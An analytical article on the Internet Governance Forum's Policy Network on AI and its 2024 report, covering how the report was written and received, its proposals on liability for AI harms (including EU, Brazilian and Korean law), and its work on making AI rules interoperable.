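# The 2024 report of the Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence

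## How the network wrote the 2024 report and what became of it

*The AI Governance We Want*, published in December 2024, recommends policies on artificial intelligence. Forty-eight people from more than twenty countries wrote it for the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI), an open volunteer group within the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly public meeting on internet policy. The report (Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez et al., 2024) covers four topics: legal responsibility for harm that AI causes, how different AI laws and standards can work together, the environmental costs of generative AI, and AI's effects on workers.

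### The forum and its AI network

The IGF grew out of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005. In the closing Tunis Agenda, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for policy dialogue, and it first met in autumn 2006. In the summary of its Riyadh meeting, the IGF (2024) describes itself as a platform for discussion. It cannot pass rules. Each yearly meeting ends with a set of "messages", short statements of what participants thought important. Governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and engineers all take part, an arrangement that UN documents call multistakeholder. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs runs the secretariat. An advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General plans the programme and approves the volunteer groups that work between meetings, including policy networks.

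The idea of a network on AI came from the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa. In the messages from that meeting, the IGF suggested that such a group might "review the implementation of different principles with appropriate tools and metrics", that is, find out what the many existing codes of AI ethics had led to in practice. The network's proposers went further in the founding paper on the IGF website, where they hoped it would become the institutional home for global research and debate on AI policy and laid out a two-year plan. The network would produce a first report in 2023. In 2024 it would draw up shared principles and feed them into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were then preparing.

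That second step did not go as planned, because states adopted the Compact in September 2024, three months before the network's second report came out. The network did, however, send comments to the consultations. The proposers had also wanted to learn from work in "non-latinate languages", having noted that most AI frameworks came from the Global North and existed in English or other "latinate" languages. The 2023 report omitted the "non-", which reversed the aim, and the network repeated the mistake in 2025.

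### The 2023 report and its chapter on gender and race

The network started in May 2023 and had five months until the next IGF meeting, in Kyoto. Members chose three topics by open brainstorming: the interoperability of AI governance; AI, gender and race; and AI and the environment. A sub-group drafted each chapter. The IGF's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023) describes five phases, from open dialogue through research, drafting and consultation to a final edit. The timetable that the IGF (2023) showed members in early September gave the wider community from 12 to 19 September to comment, and the editors only two days after that to act on the comments.

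The gender and race chapter argues that AI systems reproduce existing inequalities because they learn from data that people produce, and because the mostly white and male teams that build them don't notice. It cites error rates of 35% for Black women and 1% for white men in software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. These figures come from a 2019 magazine article by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, but the chapter states them in the present tense, as though they held for AI systems in general in 2023. A four-year-old article can't support that claim, though the direction of the gap fits the other cases the chapter cites, including the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a false facial match.

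Their most instructive case, Brazil's emergency aid during the Covid-19 pandemic, is less one-sided. The government paid the aid through a mobile app, and an algorithm granted or refused each claim with no human involved. It relied on databases that lagged behind applicants' real incomes, so many people in need got nothing. Applicants could challenge a refusal only in court, and the state could offer poor applicants limited legal help. Yet the system reached a large part of the population, and the authors judged that human officials could not have done so as quickly.

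The chapter makes ten recommendations. Several would create duties, which include human rights assessments for potentially risky AI applications and regular audits for bias. Governments would also have to assess impacts and collect data on racial discrimination in AI. The chapter says a voluntary approach to this "is not sufficient" because many countries do not collect the data that would show whether a technology harms one group more than another. Other recommendations call for national AI policies to include gender targets with deadlines and funding, and for affected communities to have seats on company committees and oversight bodies. The recommendations give no figures for the targets and name no body that would enforce the duties.

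The network presented the report in Kyoto on 11 October 2023, in a session with gender and race in its title. The session's results covered neither, and the calls to action in the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concern AI literacy and accountability. Two speakers, from India and Brazil, talked about working conditions, including those of training-data labellers and delivery drivers on app platforms. The next year, the network added labour as a topic and dropped gender and race.

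The introduction to the 2024 report gives no reason for the change. Staffing may be part of the explanation. Eleven people wrote the gender and race chapter, and only one of them, Umut Pajaro Velasquez, helped write the 2024 report, as co-leader of the liability team. Another, Eleanor Sarpong, helped to proofread it. Topics in a volunteer network tend to depend on who volunteers, although it is just as possible that people left because their topic had been dropped. Only faint traces of the topic remain in the summaries on liability and the environment, which refer to "vulnerable individuals", medical software with skewed results and biased training data. The report mentions gender and race only when it lists the topics of 2023.

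### Drafting the 2024 report

The network began work on its second report in April 2024, when it formed four sub-groups, one for each topic. Each sub-group gathered material, consulted experts and wrote its own paper, and the whole network reviewed the drafts in monthly online meetings.

The minutes of 24 July, the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting IV Summary Report* (2024), show the teams partway through their work. The liability team had circulated a first draft and received a lot of feedback, and was looking for people with legal expertise. The environment team was still reading the literature and expected to do most of its writing in August. The interoperability team was collecting examples of AI standards from different regions. The labour team wanted to hear from trade unions and from contributors in Africa and Asia. It also asked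 to discuss with the other teams how to define "AI life cycle", a phrase in its topic's title.

In October the sub-groups sent their draft papers to the whole network, which discussed them in two online workshops and sent written comments. The July calendar had scheduled meetings for 10 and 22 October. The sub-groups then finished their texts, but on 6 December, eleven days before the presentation, the parts still differed in style. According to the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting IX Summary Report* (2024), four proofreaders and the team leaders had two days left to make the style consistent before layout and final approval by the IGF secretariat.

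The author list names ten team leaders and 38 other "penholders", several of whom worked in more than one team. Going by the country next to each name, 23 of the 48 come from Asia, including the Gulf, eight from Africa, seven from Europe, and five each from the United States and from Latin America and the Caribbean. (One author gives no country, only an organisation with "Asia" in its name.) Three quarters of the 48 come from outside Europe and the United States, as do eight of the ten team leaders, four of whom are Latin American. This is an achievement for a network that wants to bring the Global South into AI policy, and it is rarer than it should be. The mix of employers is less balanced.

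| Employer | Authors | Team leaders among them |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 13 | 5 |
| Civil society groups, think tanks and foundations | 13 | 2 |
| Companies and trade associations | 7 | 1 |
| Internet and technical standards bodies | 5 | 1 |
| None (independent or individual) | 5 | 1 |
| Governments and their agencies | 3 | 0 |
| UN bodies | 2 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls, such as counting the US National Defense University as a university and Germany's development agency GIZ as government, but they do not affect the gaps in the authorship. No author lists a developer of leading AI models as their employer. The companies listed include a Pakistani bank, a Mexican health technology firm and the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. None of the labour team's thirteen members lists a trade union, so the team's July appeal brought no union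 into the authorship. In 2023, nine of the 38 authors worked for international organisations (the OECD, UNESCO, UN Women or the International Telecommunication Union). In 2024, only two of 48 did.

### What standing the report has

The published report has two parts. Part 1 is a short overview with a few pages on each topic and a selection of the recommendations. Part 2 contains the four full papers, which list all the recommendations and give the evidence and reasoning behind them. The liability paper, by a team of twenty, is 16 pages long, while the environment paper, by a team of eight, is 37.

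The report is not UN policy, although the UN's name is on the cover, and it binds nobody, including the governments and companies whose staff helped to write it. The IGF secretariat approved the text for publication, and the secretariat's consultant, Maikki Sipinen, edited it. But no government negotiated or voted on it, and according to its disclaimer, the views in it "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat". The network's mandate runs for a year at a time and, as the network explains in the IGF's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025), it has no dedicated budget for putting recommendations into effect, so the report's influence depends on other people choosing to use it.

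### Riyadh and after

The network presented the report on 17 December 2024 in the main hall of the IGF's Riyadh meeting. The session was one of 307 that week and gave six panellists 75 minutes, with part of the time for audience questions. The panel included senior officials from Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, a member of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The IGF's account of the session (IGF, 2024) records praise for the report's comprehensive analysis and its attention to neglected topics. All four rapporteurs who wrote that account had also helped write the report, so the praise should be discounted somewhat. The suggestions for improvement are more informative. They were to give guidance on implementing the recommendations, provide more frequent updates, have more contact with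 marginalised communities, and widen the treatment of liability to cover criminal responsibility and the operators of AI systems.

The report had little visible influence on the IGF's closing messages from Riyadh. In its messages on sustainability, the IGF asks governments to set clear benchmarks and manufacturers to make devices easier to repair and recycle. The environment team wanted something similar for generative AI, but the messages concern the internet as a whole and could have come from any number of sessions. In its messages on sustainability, inclusion and governance, the IGF refers readers to a collection of case studies from a sister network on internet access, but never to the AI network's report.

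According to the IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI)* page, the network would continue working on all four topics in 2025. But the plan that the advisory group approved in February 2025 focused on how the IGF and the network could gain more influence over global AI policy. The network devoted its session in Lillestrøm, Norway, on 25 June to that question. Nisar, Zunair and colleagues (2025), in *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*, report wide support among participants for the network as a way to connect local experience with global rule-making. Members used the 2024 report that year mainly as source material. They condensed it and the network's other work into "key messages", speaking points for anyone who represents the network at other AI events.

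The 2025 brief, published in November, mainly asks the IGF to make the network a permanent, year-round track on AI policy. It ends with eleven possible topics for later years, including quantum computing and health, but not liability, gender or race.

The network also lobbied the UN directly, with little success. In January 2025 it proposed holding the planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, alongside the IGF. The General Assembly chose to hold it alongside UN conferences in Geneva and New York instead. In September the network offered itself as a hub for AI research and training under the twenty-year review of the World Summit. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which states adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025, closed the review. It gives a working group of UN agencies the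 job of mapping the UN's AI training, and its paragraphs on AI do not mention the network.

In the resolution, the UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on stable funding. The IGF's earlier mandates had been temporary, the latest a ten-year extension from 2015. The General Assembly also welcomed the policy networks as a way of working and called on UN bodies to take the IGF's outcomes into account. This gives future reports a route into the UN system that the 2024 report did not have when it appeared, but they will still not be binding.

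The IGF became permanent, but its AI network had to compete again for a place in 2026. The advisory group chose four policy networks after reviewing more than 60 proposals, and the IGF (2026) announced that AI was one of them. The group also backed merging the policy networks with another format, the best practice forums. In July 2026 the network's page on the IGF website still listed the new cycle as "launching soon". The next yearly meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, which leaves the network at most five months for work that took eight months in 2024.

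## Liability for harm caused by AI

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, was a new topic for the network in 2024. Friedman Levy and colleagues argue that audits and impact assessments, the more popular ways of holding AI companies to account, can miss unexpected harms. An auditor tests a system for harms that someone has listed beforehand, such as a higher error rate for women, but AI systems change quickly and can fail in other ways. A court decides whether a particular person suffered harm and whether the company should pay, so it can deal with a type of harm that did not exist when legislators wrote the law. Companies that expect to pay for whatever goes wrong then have a reason to look for problems that no auditor would ask about. The team credits liability with encouraging seat belts, drug warnings and allergy labels.

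A 2024 Florida lawsuit fits this argument. The claimant alleges that a chatbot failed to intervene or give any warning when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The claim relies on product liability, negligence and a state law on unfair trade practices, all of which are older than such chatbots. Saunders-Medina (2025) describes the case in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a panel at the research organisation RAND. Panel participants also said that courts are not enough, because they act only after someone has suffered harm, judges often lack technical knowledge, and different courts may decide similar cases differently. The network's team accepts some of this. It suggests training judges, mentions specialised courts, and treats liability as one part of regulation, not a replacement for it.

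The incentive that liability creates is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar at Touro Law School, addressed this problem at the network's October workshop. According to the summary in the Internet Governance Forum's *Workshop on Incentivizing Accountability Through AI Liability & AI Labour Issues* (2024), he proposed using punitive damages, which exceed the harm the claimant suffered, to make developers account for risks too large to insure.

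For example, suppose a certain kind of failure usually does €1 million of harm, but one time in 10,000 it does €100 billion, far more than the developer owns. The rare disaster adds about €10 million to the expected harm from each failure. If courts award only €1 million in ordinary cases, the developer can ignore most of the risk. Adding €10 million in punitive damages to each ordinary case would make the developer take that risk into account before a disaster happens. Participants wanted the team to develop the idea further, but the final paper cites Weil's research without mentioning punitive damages. This omission is unfortunate because the team's argument relies on incentives, which are weakest when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay.

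### Kinds of liability and the problem of proof

The team concentrates on product liability and civil liability. In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. In most other civil claims, the victim must also prove negligence or the breach of a duty. Under administrative liability, a regulator fines a company for breaking the rules, whether or not anyone was harmed, and the victim gets none of the money.

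AI makes negligence hard to prove. The victim has to show what caused the harmful decision, but the system is opaque, and even an expert may be unable to tell how it weighed its inputs. The victim also has to show that the developer should have foreseen the problem, and the developer can reply that the system acts autonomously and behaves in ways its makers did not expect. It can also be unclear whom to sue, because a data supplier, a model developer, a software company and a user may all have contributed to the harm. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) call this the "many-hands problem". Strict liability removes only the argument about carelessness, so the victim still has to prove the defect and the causal link, which requires information that the company holds.

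In Riyadh, Anita Gurumurthy, the director of the Indian organisation IT for Change, warned that companies can use trade secrets to withhold information about their systems, which makes an opaque supply chain even more opaque (Internet Governance Forum, *AI Governance We Want*, 2024, transcript). The Policy Network hopes that clear liability rules will push companies towards transparency. But a company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to disclose less, so courts would need the power to order disclosure.

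She also made the request in Riyadh to cover the operators of AI systems. In her view, a government that uses AI to run its welfare system should bear some of the cost when things go wrong, because it decides where and on whom to use the AI. The team includes "deployers" in its definition of liability but never says how to work out their share. Jimena Viveros, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, called for adding criminal liability and the responsibility of states. The team had left out criminal liability because its members' countries have such different criminal justice systems. It doesn't explain why it says so little about states as defendants, although participants at the October workshop had asked about them.

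The paper's main example of administrative liability misstates the fines in the EU's AI Act. The team writes that under Article 99, companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover both for banned practices, such as subliminal manipulation, and for failures of risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight in high-risk systems. Article 99 reserves that tier for the banned practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, which for a company with a turnover of €10 billion means €300 million instead of €700 million. The team's footnotes lead to Articles 9 and 16, which set out high-risk duties, not to Article 99. The same passage appears in the October draft, the Internet Governance Forum's *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), so the network's review did not correct the error.

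### Who pays for a missed diagnosis?

The team illustrates the supply-chain problem with a diagnostic system that misses a treatable illness because of biases in its training data. It doesn't take a position on whether the hospital, the company that made the medical application, or the developer of the underlying model should pay, but it lists three options from Hacker's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), a study for the European Parliament's research service.

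Suppose the damages are €900,000 and a court has found all three parties liable. In many legal systems, the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them, say the hospital, which can then recover the others' shares. Lawyers call this second step recourse, and the three options are mainly about it.

The simplest option is to presume equal shares, so that each party pays €300,000 unless it can show it should pay less. Another is to exempt or protect small and medium-sized companies. If the application developer is a start-up and pays nothing, the hospital and the model developer might pay €450,000 each, or the patient might lose €300,000. The team doesn't say which it has in mind.

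The team describes the last option as making upstream companies, especially dominant ones, more responsible for harm. *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, published by Inside Privacy, describes a narrower measure, a ban on contract clauses that stop downstream companies from recovering money from upstream ones. If the model developer's terms of use contain such a clause and it is valid, the hospital and the application developer must each bear €450,000. If the law makes the clause void, the model developer has to pay its €300,000, but no more. It would pay extra only on the team's reading. The team gives no proportions, so the last row below is just one possibility.

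| Rule | Hospital | Application developer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Small application developer exempt, others cover its share | €450,000 | €0 | €450,000 |
| Equal shares, but the model developer's clause is valid | €450,000 | €450,000 | €0 |
| Equal shares, and the law makes the clause void | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Heavier share upstream, as the team describes it | €150,000 | €250,000 | €500,000 |

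The options can be combined. LexBlog notes, for example, that equal shares can be combined with the ban on waivers. The ban is meant to address the unequal power and information that companies in a supply chain have when they sign contracts. An audience member in Riyadh asked about this problem. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament on the panel, replied that contracts could help settle liability, but only with strong safeguards against missing information, because otherwise they would pass responsibility down to the weaker companies.

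The team's preferred approach is the chain of responsibility, which it takes from Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law. As the team describes it, each party must make sure that the next one can meet the required standards. In the example, the model developer would have to check that the application developer knows what is missing from the training data and can test for it. The application developer would have to check that the hospital's patients resemble those in its tests, and that the staff know when not to trust the result. If the model developer hid the gap in its data, it broke the chain and might owe the full €900,000. If it disclosed the gap and the application developer sold the product anyway, the application developer would owe the money instead. If both were careless, the court would still have to divide the sum between them, without a formula for doing so.

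The chain, in which each party has a duty towards the next, is useful for finding out who failed but less useful for deciding how much each party owes. Elsewhere in the paper, the chain means a different rule, which places a heavier burden on the companies at the source.

The Australian law doesn't match either description very well. It requires everyone with influence over a truck journey, including those who schedule the trip and those who load or receive the goods, to ensure the safety of their own transport activities as far as reasonably practicable. The authorities enforce this by prosecution, with fines and, in the worst cases, prison. The law belongs largely to criminal law, which the team had decided to leave out, and was not designed to divide compensation among companies. The paper's reference for the model is an academic article on human-machine teams rather than the law itself.

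### The argument over strict liability

The team says it does not advocate any specific framework, but it relies heavily on Noto La Diega and Bezerra, who see a case for strict liability across the EU. They consider it insufficient to ease the burden of proof for victims when AI systems behave unpredictably. Viveros argued similarly in Riyadh that anyone who uses a technology they cannot fully control should accept responsibility for whatever happens.

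The main objection to liability rules is their economic effect. MediaLaws, in *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, lists the risks that Hacker's study weighs: less innovation (especially by small companies), more frivolous lawsuits, and fewer useful AI products. The last risk is easy to overlook because the people affected won't know who is responsible. If the maker of a good diagnostic system leaves the market, some patients it would have helped will go undiagnosed. ECIPE, in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, cites a rough European Commission estimate that the EU's planned changes to product liability would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average.

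Supporters of strict liability can reply that the harm costs the same whoever pays for it. Without liability, the patient pays, despite having no control over the training data. Insurance premiums are also a small part of most companies' costs, so a 25% increase may matter less than it sounds, and insurers can charge careful developers less. In 2020 the European Parliament suggested a compromise, with strict liability only for high-risk systems, compulsory insurance and a cap on damages. This seems reasonable for physical injury but less convincing for harms such as hurt feelings or lost opportunities, where the sums are harder to estimate and weak claims are easier to bring.

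### The four recommendations

The team wants a Global AI Liability Task Force, in which experts from different legal systems would draw up common principles and explore an international framework. The aim is to stop companies from moving to countries with lenient rules. The team does not say who would appoint the experts or pay for them, when they should finish, or whether the result should be a treaty.

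The report does offer models, but it gets one of them wrong. The team writes that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, negotiated the Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers. Governments negotiated the convention in 1999 at a conference of the UN's civil aviation agency. The team cites a position paper by the trade body, which probably explains the error, but the error matters because the proposal is about who should write the rules on liability.

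The report also cites international conventions on nuclear accidents, which make a plant's operator strictly liable and generally shield its suppliers, so victims know whom to sue. A discussion of whether AI needs something similar would have been useful.

The report calls the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, a "promising starting point". Article 14 requires member countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and to ensure that affected people can get relevant information and lodge a complaint. But it requires these remedies only as far as a country's existing international obligations do, and it leaves their form to national law. It doesn't specify whether liability should be strict or how a hospital and a developer should split the compensation, so it would change little for the patient in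 the example.

The team's most problematic recommendation is that legislators write industry standards, from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, into liability rules. Companies could then use compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The team does not name the standards that should count, or say whether compliance would be a full defence or just one piece of evidence. Nor does it explain what compliance would mean under strict liability, which applies however careful the company was. One of the team's members works for IEEE, whose ethics certification the paper commends more than once.

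Standards and audits address problems that someone thought of in advance. If compliance protected a company from claims, the protection would be most harmful in the cases the team cares about, where the harm is new. The application developer in the example might be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards in the paper, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Certification does not guarantee that a given product finds the illness in every group of patients. Viveros added in Riyadh that voluntary schemes and self-regulation don't work without enforcement.

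Participants in the RAND discussion, however, favoured "safe harbours", which protect companies that follow good practice, because they give companies a reason to comply. Small developers in particular need to know what the law expects of them. The best solution is probably for courts to treat compliance as evidence of care, but never as immunity, and to treat a breach of the standard as evidence against the company. That would keep most of the incentive to comply while still allowing companies to be held liable for harms the standard did not foresee.

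The team recommends only a study of whether the chain of responsibility could work for AI. This is sensible, given how loosely the paper describes the model, but the team doesn't say who should carry out the study. A useful study would examine how the Australian law has worked in practice and whether software companies, which may have thousands of customers they never meet, could check on the next party in the chain.

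The last recommendation is to build capacity in Global Majority countries through legal and technical training, digital infrastructure and digital literacy. The paper describes lending software in some African countries that learns mainly from the records of urban men, and so may reject rural applicants who have always repaid their debts. Countries need people who can investigate such cases and courts that can understand the findings. But the paper names no funder, budget or target. It also combines the specific problem of investigating harm caused by AI with the much broader one of widening internet access. In Bangladesh, according to the paper, about 37% of rural people and 54% of urban people use the internet. Closing that gap would be good for many reasons, but it would not give a judge access to a foreign company's training data.

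### What has happened to the laws

The team surveyed fifteen countries and regions and found that most had hardly begun to deal with AI liability. Some entries are weak. The one on Iran, for example, suggests that the word "anyone" in the country's civil liability law could include AI machines, which would leave victims suing a machine that has no money. The team considered the EU the most advanced and named Brazil as another notable example. Both have since moved away from special liability rules for AI.

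In the EU, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The company could have tried to disprove this. Hacker wanted to extend the proposal to general-purpose AI and turn it into a regulation covering all software. MediaLaws cites reports that France, Italy and Denmark restated their objections to the directive in November 2024.

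Benifei told the audience in Riyadh that Europe was working on new AI liability legislation. Eight weeks later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). A global task force will find it much harder to agree on who pays for harm, given that EU governments could not agree on rules of evidence even though they already share a parliament and a court.

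The revised Product Liability Directive remains in force. It covers software, including standalone AI systems and AI components of other products (Latham & Watkins, *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force*, 2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The patient in the example could use it if the diagnostic system is new enough, because it covers physical injury. People who lose a job or a loan to a biased algorithm generally could not, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, although bias in hiring and lending is among the first harms the team mentions. The withdrawn directive could have helped these people where national law allows a claim.

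The European Parliament published another study in July 2025. It calls for a separate strict liability law for high-risk AI, on the grounds that neither directive deals adequately with the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The proposal is close to what Noto La Diega and Bezerra had wanted, but it is only a recommendation.

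The report describes the original text of Brazil's bill 2338/2023. Suppliers and operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, in proportion to their part in the damage. For other systems, the law would have presumed the company at fault unless it proved otherwise. On 10 December 2024, a week before the session in Riyadh, the Senate passed a different version. It leaves compensation to the existing consumer and civil codes, though judges can shift the burden of proof when the workings of an AI system make it too hard for victims to prove their case. Companies remain strictly liable to consumers under the consumer code. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

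The South Korean bill in the survey had already lapsed when the report appeared, because the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The bill, from February 2023, would have made operators of high-risk AI pay for harm they caused by breaking its rules, with a committee to mediate disputes. The next Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. That law imposes safety and transparency duties, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but does not create a special compensation system, so victims have to sue under ordinary law.

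## Making AI laws, standards and data rules work together

Interoperability usually means that different machines can exchange data and work together, but the network also applies the word to laws, standards and policies. The IGF's 2023 report defines the interoperability of AI governance as a framework with three parts: tools and measures for guiding and developing AI, interactions among stakeholders, and agreed ways to communicate and cooperate. Two regulators with different tests for bias would fit this definition if, for example, each could interpret the other's results and both knew how to settle a disagreement. The 2023 group agreed on the wording among themselves and did not survey how other people use the term.

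In the 2024 report's interoperability paper, a team led by Yik Chan Chin and three others says it adopts this 2023 definition but in fact changes it. The main text adds legal, semantic (shared meanings) and technical layers. The appendix replaces "guiding and developing" AI with "developing and implementing" it, so the definition no longer requires the tools to guide AI. The analysis then uses a different division, into legal, technical and data interoperability. These changes are untidy, but the last division is the most useful because legislators, engineers and data protection authorities would each have different work to do. Outside the network, a 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, repeats the 2023 definition in a footnote.

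### Legal, technical and data interoperability

Legal interoperability lets different legal frameworks coexist, so a company can work under several of them without needless difficulty. Technical interoperability lets AI systems communicate by following the same software and hardware standards. Data interoperability lets organisations share and reuse data without losing its meaning, quality or security. It also covers privacy. For each kind, the team set out to list the instruments that already work, the barriers, and the tensions between rival approaches.

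| Kind | Working instruments | Barriers | Tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Regional and international frameworks; unified AI regulators; cooperation on AI safety; UN General Assembly resolutions | Fragmented rules; too little involvement of groups outside government; few details on implementation | Unequal maturity of governance; binding or voluntary rules; regulators with different powers; different risk categories; global cooperation or local autonomy |
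| Technical | Cooperation among standards bodies; regional and national programmes; industry self-regulation and technical integration | No widely adopted standards; uneven adoption across regions | Top-down or bottom-up standards; binding or voluntary standards; unequal access to AI technology |
| Data and privacy | None listed | None listed | Cost of compliance; missing data protection laws; outsized influence of leading AI countries; isolated data and scarce resources; conflicting security rules and geopolitics |

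(The team gives technical barriers and tensions as a single list, so the split in that row is approximate.)

The team makes some of its most ambitious proposals on data, but it has no working instrument to offer there. It names agreements to build on, such as the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, but fewer than 20 African countries have ratified that convention. Some of the legal instruments are also weak. The Arab AI Council coordinates its members' policies but has no power to enforce them, and the two General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Two of the American examples soon changed. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

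The best instrument in the paper is a modest comparison between Singapore's AI testing toolkit, AI Verify, and the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Officials from both countries marked which parts of the two documents correspond, and neither government had to change its rules. A company that has worked through one can now see how much of the other it has covered.

From this the team sensibly concludes that AI, unlike railways and the internet, does not always need a common standard. A train cannot run on the wrong gauge, but China and the United States could use different frameworks for managing AI risk as long as somebody can translate between them. Xiao Zhang, the deputy director of China's internet registry, took a different view at a workshop in Riyadh on the day of the network's session. According to Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance*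 (2024), Zhang wanted AI to become "one ecosystem", like the internet with its shared technical protocols. The team's view is more convincing for laws, because a company can usually obey two different laws if it pays for the extra work, whereas computers cannot exchange messages without a common protocol.

### Checking two sets of rules for one hiring system

The team recommends that lawmakers carry out "interoperability checks". Lawmakers would first screen existing laws for barriers, such as limits on where companies may store data, vague licences, or contradictory requirements for the same process. They would then test whether different countries' laws are compatible. The method closely follows a 2017 EU framework for public administrations, which the paper cites. Unlike most pairs of countries, EU members share a legislature and a court that can remove a contradiction once someone finds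 it.

The paper contains no worked example. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and wants customers in both the EU and Singapore.

The first step, screening, shows that the two jurisdictions classify the software differently. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the category depends mainly on what the software is for. Brando Benifei said in Riyadh that the decision to regulate workplace AI this way had been debated. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the company has to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Singapore, according to the team, rates AI systems by their potential impact on individuals and society. Its AI guidance is largely voluntary and leaves much of the judgement to companies. An employer might rate the impact as low if a recruiter still reads every application, and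 as high if the software rejects people on its own.

EU data law also restricts transferring personal data out of the EU without safeguards, so the company can't simply send European applicants' CVs to Singapore to train its next screening model.

The second step is more encouraging, because the rules differ but don't contradict each other. Nothing in Singapore's guidance stops a company from doing everything the AI Act requires. A company that meets the EU's requirements can sell in Singapore with little extra work, as long as it also follows local data and employment law. A Singaporean company that has followed only the voluntary guidance can't sell in the EU with so little extra work. It would benefit from a comparison showing which AI Verify tests overlap with EU requirements. But the tests would count in the EU only if EU law recognised them, which is a political decision.

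Even then, the EU and Singapore should not accept each other's results automatically. A bias test on applicants in Germany gives little evidence of how the software treats Malay applicants in Singapore. The two regulators could agree on how to run the test and report the result, but someone would still have to rerun it with local data. The team recommends mutual recognition without distinguishing a shared method from a shared result, a distinction that matters for any system whose errors vary between populations.

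Mutaz Ghuni, a Saudi deputy minister on the Riyadh panel, said investors often ask him whether complying with another country's law means they also comply with Saudi law (Internet Governance Forum transcript). In this example, the answer depends on which country the company starts in.

### Gaps in coordination

The team finds seven gaps. The main one is that no globally accepted mechanism coordinates regional and multilateral efforts. The EU, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and others each write their own rules or guidance, and nobody is responsible for identifying where these conflict. The other gaps are inconsistent frameworks, little input from the Global South, no consensus on values and aims, weak collaboration among stakeholders, incompatible technology, and different ethical views of what AI is for.

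Several of these overlap, and some are more urgent than others. Engineers can solve incompatible data formats, but different views of fairness may be permanent, and it is not obvious that a global body should try to remove them. The paper could also have used another edit, since the appendix's passage about the Global South still contains a note explaining that someone added the word "unique" for emphasis.

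### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The 2023 report makes eight recommendations on interoperability. The 2024 paper makes 25, so the network added much more than it removed.

| 2023 recommendation | What happened to it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Agree what needs to be addressed globally | Sharpened: also agree what does not, with six suggested areas |
| Encourage investment in governance infrastructure, including international research funds | Mostly dropped: a line on joint research projects remains |
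| Strengthen legislative cooperation | Kept, and sharpened by a call for shared risk categories |
| Foster regional initiatives and link them globally | Kept, with a clearer role for the UN |
| Strengthen capacity building | Sharpened: a programme on data governance, with possible funders |
| Reduce regional disparities by sharing best practice | Dropped as a separate item and merged into regional partnerships |
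| Monitor progress towards policy goals | Replaced by a system for reporting practical problems |
| Strengthen the IGF | Sharpened: more resources, a role in following up the Global Digital Compact, and a global AI policy dialogue |

The change in monitoring is a loss. The 2023 recommendation would have tracked progress against goals. Companies can usefully report that two laws conflict, but their reports won't show whether governments have done what they promised, so the network needed both kinds of monitoring.

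The first recommendation is still too broad. The team suggests concentrating on safety and risk, technical standards, data privacy, ethics, training data and capacity building, which covers most of the subject. Chin gave a better list at the Riyadh workshop: risk categories and the evaluation of models, liability, the risks of training data, and technical standards. Liability is not on the team's list, although another team in the same report wants harmonised principles for it. Zhang objected at the workshop that 2.6 billion people have no internet access, so for them the lack of AI matters more than its risks. A global agenda should matter to countries beyond those leading in AI.

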